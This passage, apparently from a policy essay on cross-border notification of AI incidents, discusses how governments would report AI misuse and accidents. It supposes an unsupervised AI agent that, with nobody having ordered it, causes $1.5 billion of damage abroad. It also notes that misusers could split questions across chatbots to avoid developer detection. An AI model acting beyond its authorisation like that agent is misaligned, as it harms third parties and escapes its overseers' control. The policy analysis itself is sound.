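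In the interchangeable-models case, the duty to notify depends only on whether the group used the developer's model, so the existence of rival models does not affect it. Rival models can make detection harder, because a group that divided its questions among three chatbots might leave each developer with a third of a plan that is not alarming by itself. If the group ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer would have any record. Only the government investigating the attack could then give notice, and other governments could use its warning to look for similar attempts.

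The case for an early message is strongest for the unsupervised agent. A country that suffers $1.5 billion of damage from foreign servers could easily mistake the damage for a hostile state's attack. Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before the developer identified the agents as its own. A government could retaliate against a rival within four days, so a message that the agent "may be ours and nobody ordered this" would be useful long before investigators were sure.

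A government may hesitate to send that message if the injured state could use it to claim reparation under the rules of state responsibility. The members could copy the EU code's assurance that a report admits no wrongdoing, and agree that no tribunal may treat a notification as evidence of fault. They would also have to decide whether the channel covers purely commercial losses. If it covers only threats to national security, as in the original American proposal, a government whose agent had ruined a foreign retailer could say it had no duty to notify anyone.
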